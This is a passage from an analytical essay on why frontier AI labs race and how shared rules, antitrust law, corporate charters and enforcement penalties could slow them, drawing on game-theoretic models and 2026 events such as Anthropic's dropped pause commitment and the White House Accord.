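A lab that delays alone also pays *r*, but it gets less in return. With *N* labs, its own systems carry one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its month of delay removes only *V*/*N*. It also falls a month behind its rivals. How much this costs depends on *κ*, which measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and on *π*, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, or *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). If the labs are level, falling a month behind costs the lab a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of the value of its stake. It accepts the month only if

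*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*,

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 percent a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, which follows from a *B* of 1 and a *Π* of 3. Each lab then has a business worth 1 and a one-in-three chance at a prize of 3, so its stake is worth 2. Falling a month behind lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its stake by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Discounting adds 0.25 percent, bringing the loss to 2.75 percent. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard its delay removes, the month has to be worth three times as much, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, it has to be worth only 0.25 percent.

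In the formula, *Nr* is 0.75 percent and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* is 7.5 percent. *Nr* is larger than *r* because a lab that waits bears the whole loss from waiting but shares the added safety with its rivals. The second term is the lab's loss from giving rivals a better chance at the prize. The industry as a whole doesn't lose this, because one of the labs wins the prize whatever the pace.

The difference between the two hurdles greatly affects speed and risk. The table lists Gan's main results, from the most dangerous arrangement to the least.

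| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
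| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common delay of 12 months removes 28 percentage points of risk, and extending it to 51 months removes another 41, so the early months reduce risk more than the later ones. This fits Amodei's view that even a year or two of extra research could greatly reduce the danger. A rule could therefore do much good without stopping development for long.

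These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The value of *κ* is the one that makes the model's labs spend that share. The 8.3 percent is therefore the value needed to explain a race of that speed, and nobody has measured it inside a real company.

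Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent risk at full speed, which is the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of the earlier 69. A racing lab will wait a month only if the month is worth at least 1.7 percent, about seven times what a common rule requires.

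The two extra disadvantages of waiting alone reinforce each other. If speed won no prize, the modelled risk in the 75 percent case would fall to 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize but each took into account all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would be 33 percent. Making the prize less lopsided would therefore slow the labs even without a limit on speed. Tan also recommends sharing the prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause.

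In Gan's model, risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. A two-lab race like the one Amodei described at Davos is therefore less dangerous than a four-lab race even if the labs agree on nothing, though they still take far more risk than they would under a common rule. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. They also find that commitment devices improve welfare in some circumstances.

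A rule must limit the speed of capability research to have the effects in the table. When every lab in Gan's model has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on that research lowers the risk to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

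In this model, the labs would slow down as much as under a common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard that its own research added. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

Gan's common rule maximises the combined value of the three companies and does not count deaths or losses outside them, so it may not be the best rule for the public. If the model counted these harms, the best rule would presumably be at least as strict.

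### What one lab achieves by slowing alone

Defenders of the developers sometimes say that it is useless for one firm to slow down alone. Some critics answer that anyone who believes the warnings should stop development. Gan's one-lab case is relevant to both claims.

In the model, when one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent, which delays them by about two months. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves, so slowing alone is still quite useful. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 10 percent, this delays it by about ten months and lowers the risk to 68 percent. If all three labs make that cut, the risk falls to 52 percent.

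A lab that slows down alone ends up worse off. If *B* is 1 and *Π* is 3, Gan's payoff formula gives each lab about 0.48 when all three race. If one lab slows almost to a stop while the others continue, its payoff falls to about 0.38, because its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to roughly one in eighty. Its rivals get about 1.0 each, since they are safer and have one fewer competitor. Under the common rule, every lab gets about 1.6.

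These payoffs have the same pattern as those of Schelling's hockey players, so "if you believe it, stop" is poor advice for a company that cares only about its own value, even if it fully accounts for its own destruction. It is better advice for a company that puts the public's survival first, because giving up about a fifth of its value would cut everyone's risk by 18 percentage points. When such a company says it cannot slow down alone, it may mean that it is unwilling to give up that much value.

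The 18 points depend on some generous assumptions. About 14 of them come from the slowing lab's own share of the hazard, which Gan sets at a third. If the danger came mainly from whichever system was most advanced, stopping one of three equally advanced labs would reduce it very little. The other 4 points come from the rivals slowing down a little, which they might not do. Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but speed up if the prize is small.

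The labs in the model are also equally careful. A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals, like the more careful player in Tan's model, would expect its withdrawal to help less, or even to make things worse. Outsiders have good reason to be wary of this argument, since every company in a race can claim to be the safer one.

### Partners who gain from being regulated

Firms can also want a binding rule when they are business partners. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, both firms can invest in safety, and they share the revenue, which is higher when the product is safer.

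Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the general developer adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product's safety level to 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

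Suppose a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.5 from the general developer and at least 1 from the specialist. Each firm adds 0.5 to the product's safety, receives 0.5 in revenue, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25 as profit. The product is twice as safe as it was without the rule, and both firms earn a third more.

The two firms could not reach this outcome through an unenforced promise. Once the general developer had added its 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and keep 0.3125. The general developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earned with no agreement. Expecting this, it would not invest. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that both firms would be willing to pay for, and they suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

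The benefit to both depends on whom the rule binds. The table shows what happens when the regulator sets a minimum for the specialist alone, with revenue still split equally.

| Rule | Safety added by the general developer | Final safety | General developer keeps | Specialist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
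| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |

A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. The general developer knows that the law will make the specialist reach 0.4 anyway, so it can invest nothing and receive 0.2, slightly more than the 0.1875 it kept before. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

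If only the specialist has to reach 1, the product is as safe as when the law binds both firms, but the general developer takes all the profit. The general developer prefers this to the other three arrangements. So a firm can gain from a rule that binds it, and gain more from one that binds only its partner. This somewhat supports Seip's remark that people in politics try only to bind others.

These two firms are partners in a supply chain, and the specialist is tempted to rely on its partner's work, whereas a frontier developer is tempted to overtake its rivals. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safety, which may not hold for dangers that fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Under the model, a profit-seeking firm can sincerely want a law that binds it, but this is no evidence about whether OpenAI and Anthropic want one for the same reason.

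### When two rivals can pace themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps to it. Real companies can watch one another and respond, which makes self-interest more likely to lead to restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms could hold each other to a safe pace without a law.

In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a full race. A safety threshold, which stands for what researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, but only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Pacing means both firms advance at the same speed as the threshold.

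The outcome depends on the hazard above the threshold. Suppose this hazard is constant, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible in equilibrium because each firm would rather take the risk and enjoy the faster growth.

If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1 here, an all-out race is no longer stable. A firm with a small lead can gain by staying at the safety threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. This works only for a firm that is ahead. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the claim that "slowing alone is useless" is true for the other, because the danger depends on the more advanced system and pausing removes none of it.

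If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing can last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that are level get 0.40 each if they both pace and about 0.345 each if they both race. Both firms prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down if its rival is determined to race. In this range, a law could help mainly by letting each firm know what the other will do.

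The firms can sustain pacing in this middle range with a threat. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever departs from it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat is believable because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races. They also find that pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the firms are more patient, or the danger is greater.

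Two firms could therefore do without a prohibition, but only under demanding conditions. They must not already be far above the threshold, because a leader too far ahead would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up. The model has only two firms, and work on larger numbers suggests that more competitors usually make a race worse. The firms also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. A hazard can therefore be low enough for both firms to race but still far too high for the public, and then only an outside limit would slow them.

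The threat also depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. AI companies often develop models months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and revealing it. During that delay, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheats gets about 0.345 if its rival notices at once and about 0.417 if its rival never notices. Honest pacing gives it 0.40, so a firm does better by cheating once the delay is long enough. Pacing can survive any delay when the hazard is above 1, but it fails even with a very short delay when the hazard is below 0.5.

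*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart after stopping. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they cannot observe each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, because a team that learns of a close rival cuts its safety precautions to stay in front. The teams in that model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so knowing about each other's progress helps to restrain them. Which effect is stronger among real developers probably depends on whether they have already begun to hold back. A firm that is racing may hurry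 when it learns that a rival is close, while two firms that are holding back need to know about each other's progress to be sure that neither is cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the research group METR, could shorten the delay by tracking models before release. Anthropic accepted such evaluators in September, but an evaluator at one company reassures only that company's competitors, so each firm still needs the others to accept evaluators.

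## Why a firm's own promises and private pacts do not hold

Without legislation, developers that want to hold back can each promise to stop at a dangerous point, or they can agree among themselves to slow down. Companies have tried both. But a firm can usually withdraw its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, which would make it hard to enforce.

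### How a sincere promise fails

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, is the classic treatment of time inconsistency. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain. Suppose it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build and the government pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would avoid the problem.

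A developer that promises to stop training at some danger threshold is in a similar position. The promise can attract cautious staff, reassure customers and officials, and perhaps encourage rivals to promise the same. By the time the developer reaches the threshold, it has received most of these benefits but has yet to bear the losses from stopping.

Competition adds to the temptation. Suppose two firms expect to reach a dangerous level of capability in a few years, and a rule would make the first to get there wait. Using invented numbers, say the pause is worth 10 to each firm in reduced risk. It also lets the follower catch up, which shifts expected winnings worth 25 from the leader to the follower.

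| | Reduced risk | Change in expected prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm, before it knows who will lead | 10 | 0 on average | 10 |
| Leader at the threshold | 10 | −25 | −15 |
| Follower at the threshold | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Before either firm knows who will lead, each has an even chance of losing 15 or gaining 35 from the rule. Both expect to gain 10, so both sincerely support it. At the threshold, the leader opposes the rule because it now knows it is ahead and would lose 15, although its estimate of the danger has not changed.

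Firms therefore do best to ask for the rule early, before the likely winner becomes obvious. A firm that puts its chance of leading at *p* expects to gain 35 − 50*p* from the rule, which is positive only if *p* is below 70 percent. In September 2026, Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race, although a lead of a few months can disappear quickly.

The penalty also has to exceed 15, since a leader facing a smaller one would rather accept it and carry on. If the leader thinks it has only an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 30. Embarrassment over a broken promise might hurt a firm, but probably less than losing the lead in a very valuable market.

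The form of the limit also matters. A fixed threshold stops the leader first, so the leader is unusually likely to regret a promise to stop there. A rule that delays both firms equally, like the common rule in Gan's model, does not shift any of the prize between them, and the leader in this example would still gain 10 from it.

Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments, so a law is not automatically safe from the same temptation. They suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having Congress set economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. A company could write a similar delay into its safety policy, but its board could remove the delay unless someone outside the company had to agree to changes.

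### What changes before the test

The 10 and the 25 in the example are unlikely to stay fixed for years, because several ordinary business developments make a pause more expensive than it was when the company promised one.

Investors make it harder for a firm to keep a promise to pause. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* notes that Anthropic published its conditional offer to pause less than a week after it had confidentially filed to go public and closed a funding round that valued it at nearly $965 billion. Karpf adds that it was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy at such prices are counting on rapid growth, and a long pause would cost them far more than it would have cost the company's first backers. Spending commitments also make pausing harder, because a developer that has contracted for years of computing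 power must pay for it whether or not it trains a new model.

Employees who own shares also lose money when the company slows down. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman while staff were preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and was not trying to enforce a pause. Employees may also have acted out of loyalty, or out of anger at the board's poor explanation. Still, directors who ordered a pause would have to expect similar resistance.

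The people who make a promise may leave the firm. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Finally, a rival may be close behind. The firm then has more to lose by waiting, and its managers can make the respectable, and possibly correct, argument that a less careful company would take the lead.

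### Charters, boards and trusts

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains perhaps the best-known promise of this kind. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

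OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough, shares its values and is close enough to succeeding, and it attached no penalty to breaking the promise. Keeping the promise would also be hard for a company that is behind, because it would have to give up its own chance of winning, not merely wait. A company that did not want to do this could plausibly find some fault with the rival's values.

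OpenAI also tried to control its later motives through its ownership structure. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit so that it would not make decisions for shareholders, and at the time it had none. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it removed the cap in a restructuring that left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets, negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. This gave people outside OpenAI some power over the change, which they do not have over the charter clause.

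Anthropic instead gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its directors. This helps against pressure from investors because the trustees don't profit from speed. But Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore weakest when nearly all the shareholders agree, as they might if a pause threatened the value of their shares.

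| Device | Who can undo it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | OpenAI's board | Criticism from the public and staff |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's trust | Shareholders | They need a very large majority |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Criticism from the public and staff |

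State law has recently given published safety policies a little more force. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer can still withdraw a promise by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's February 2026 decision

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. *What the people building frontier AI actually said*, Frontier Voices' collection of executives' statements, lists the decision among cases where safety commitments conflicted with competitive pressure.

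The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The old commitment was also conditional, since a 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

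Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve the strongest security measures in its plan without government help.

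Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the move but worried about its effect. A fixed threshold gives a company a definite point where it has to stop. Without one, danger can rise gradually and never set off an alarm. PYMNTS reports a related criticism that Anthropic's later offer to pause if others did puts the burden on the whole industry instead of on the company giving the warning.

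Kaplan also said that stopping would not have helped anyone. That is doubtful if Gan's model is even roughly right, because in the model one lab's near-total restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does. However, the model leaves out Anthropic's claim that its rivals would be less careful.

The decision shows that the policy was not a commitment device, because Anthropic could withdraw its promise when keeping it threatened to harm the company. Anthropic may still have been sincere in 2023, and it may have been right to change its mind. Its remarks about unclear tests concern evidence, which a sensible rule should take into account, but no outsider had to agree that this reason was enough. Its remarks about competitors describe the pressure that a commitment device has to withstand.

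### When rivals agree to slow down

If one company's promise fails because its rivals are not bound, the companies might try making a joint promise. On September 3, 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California proposed this in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for law. They left the companies to set the limits and proposed no penalties.

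Nine days later, in the essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explains that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not join them. Altman told Fortune that the industry had to put egos and competition aside. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) took him to be suggesting that a coordinated plan might come soon.

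On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public.

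A company that asks whether coordination is lawful can create evidence against itself. The plaintiffs rely particularly on Amodei's written statement that certain conversations would need a waiver, which they treat as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these later statements as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

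These are only allegations. Companies may lawfully reach the same view separately, and working together on safety tests is not the same as agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

### Why safety may not be a defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason" by asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it. AI developers compete largely by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly looks a little like an agreement among manufacturers to produce less.

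In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the obvious defence of such an agreement, that it makes everyone safer. The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, saying that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

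The 1978 decision is an awkward precedent for developers who argue for a slowdown on the grounds that competition makes AI dangerous. The complaint does not accuse them of faking their concerns, as Stan notes, and it might not have to under that decision.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether competitors who coordinate the pace of AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. One respondent cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials began to weigh competition against safety, they would soon have to weigh it against many other social goals. Another said industries had long used safety as a cover for standards that limited competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the survey is better evidence of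 the arguments than of how common each view is.

### What the law already permits

Much joint safety work is probably lawful. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* identifies several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

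Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and the development of standards. Members of a joint venture that notify the government in advance also face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose a lawsuit.

This helps companies that want to run a safety laboratory together, but much less with a slowdown, because the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research. Its protection for standards covers the organisation that writes them but not the companies taking part. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities would therefore carry much less legal risk for developers than agreeing on how fast to build the next one.

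Companies can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured asking for one. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers, from suing.

### What a waiver or a sponsor could add

Congress could go further and exempt some agreements. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. This exemption would let one company warn another about an attack, but it would not cover an agreement to delay training. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption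 a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. A broad exemption would be valuable to companies that wanted to avoid competing for reasons other than safety.

The president could also sponsor a pact under the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants who follow the procedure a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. A pacing agreement would be a much less familiar use, since its purpose would be to hold production back.

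Political approval alone does not protect companies from antitrust law. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, the companies agreed to adopt internal controls and meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, and cites a law firm's warning that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A statement from the five state legislators could not protect companies either. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the companies' conduct under it.

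An American waiver would also leave developers unprotected abroad. Constantin reports that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies there must judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful and defend it afterwards if they are wrong.

Asking a government for a law is much safer than making a private pact. US courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even when the law they want would reduce competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Developers can therefore lawfully lobby together for a limit that they might not be allowed to agree on privately. Even a sincere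 company has this reason to prefer legislation to a pact, although it might ask for both, as cigarette makers did when they sought antitrust protection for a joint withdrawal from broadcast advertising.

### Whether a lawful pact would last

If Congress granted the waiver, labs would no longer face the threat of lawsuits, but they would still gain from cheating. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the pace of a common rule would fail. At that pace, another month of delay is worth far less than a self-interested lab would demand, so every signatory would do better by speeding up again, whatever it had intended when it signed.

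Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) are more hopeful about voluntary agreements, provided that someone punishes firms that break them. Their paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, models pairs of firms that can either follow or skip safety precautions. Skipping them makes a firm faster but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns more.

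In this example, the prize is worth 100, a careless firm works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and a careless winner faces a 60 percent chance of disaster. The payoffs below list the firm's own first and leave out small costs and earnings along the way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Firm is careless | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

Two careful firms share the prize and expect 50 each. A careless firm beats a careful one and finishes sooner, which makes the prize worth 150 to it over the shorter race. It has only a 40 percent chance of keeping the prize, so it expects 60. Each firm therefore does better by being careless, but when both are careless each expects 30, and both would prefer the 50 they would get by both being careful.

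At this speed, the conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, firms learn to be careful without help. Below it, both firms earn more by taking the risk, so a regulator that punished every careless firm would make them worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, which is their main reason for preferring commitments. Regulators may not know how dangerous a technology is until companies have built it.

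In one proposed solution, two firms can agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and nobody punishes a firm that openly refuses. If a firm accepts and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that does this also harms itself somewhat. In the main examples, the penalty cuts the cheating firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful firm.

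In much of the range where firms need help, the most successful strategy is to accept the agreement, keep it with anyone who accepts, punish cheats, and be careless with anyone who refuses. A firm that refuses then gets 30 instead of 60, because its rival no longer holds back for it. This resembles Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do the same. When the risk is low, firms stay out of the agreement, which harms nobody. But when the partner loses a lot by punishing a cheat, some firms sign and cheat anyway.

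The result is encouraging for conditional promises, but it depends on several things that AI developers lack. A company has no lawful way to cut a rival's speed by two-thirds, and companies that jointly punished a rival could face another antitrust claim. They would also have to detect the cheating, which is difficult when training is private. More importantly, in the model, a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. If it also harmed rivals and the public, letting firms stay out of the agreement would be much less attractive, because those that refused would endanger everyone who had accepted.

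Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to make firms comply. An American court will not enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so developers would first need the government to make their agreement lawful. They would then have to include penalties larger than the gain from breaking the agreement, and give a third party the power to collect them.

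## What a rule must contain to bind the firms that asked for it

A developer that cannot rely on its own promises, and cannot safely make a pact with its rivals, needs a rule that somebody else enforces. Whether the rule holds depends on whom it covers, what triggers the limit, how breaches are detected, what the penalty is, and how hard the rule is to repeal. Weakness in one of these can make the others ineffective. A heavy fine won't deter breaches that nobody can detect, and a strict limit that leaves out the fastest rival may only change which firm wins the race.

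### When breaking the rule stops paying

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*q* × *F* > *g*,

where *q* is the chance that a regulator discovers a breach, *F* is the penalty, and *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret training run would be worth $4 billion to a developer. If the regulator has a 20 percent chance of discovering it, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter the run. If evaluators working inside the company raise that chance to 80 percent, a penalty above $5 billion is enough. A $1 billion fine would fail even if the regulator caught every offender, because the company would still gain $3 billion.

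Very large fines are hard to enforce because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A regulator could instead forbid the developer to use or sell a model it trained illegally. The developer would then lose most of its gain, however large, and legislators would not have to estimate that gain in advance. But the regulator has to impose the ban before the developer uses the model to build a better one. Delay also weakens fines, since a company that has already won the race may consider a fine two years later well worth paying.

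*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two countries that agree to pause. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds but only 1.0 if the other country finds out in time, because the other country then starts racing again. Successful cheating is therefore worth 0.7 more than keeping the agreement, but discovery lowers the value of cheating by 2.2, so a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

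Inspection can deter a government that calculates correctly even if cheating would succeed 68 percent of the time, which helps answer the complaint that no inspection system for AI could be reliable enough. Inspection at that level offers much less protection against a government that miscalculates and cheats anyway.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is strongest on coverage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The accord includes Huang, who opposed Amodei's September plan, and Zuckerberg, whose views on limits had been unclear. It does not cover foreign developers or American companies that didn't sign.

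The companies agreed to four layers of control and audit. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

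These layers might well reveal dangers that managers would otherwise miss. But the accord sets no trigger (a level of capability or risk at which a company must stop) and no limit on speed. It also does not require companies to publish their audit results, as Gan points out, so a company could not use them to confirm that a rival was holding back.

The accord also carries no penalty. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Moral obligation can influence people who already accept it, but a company that broke the accord would risk only embarrassment.

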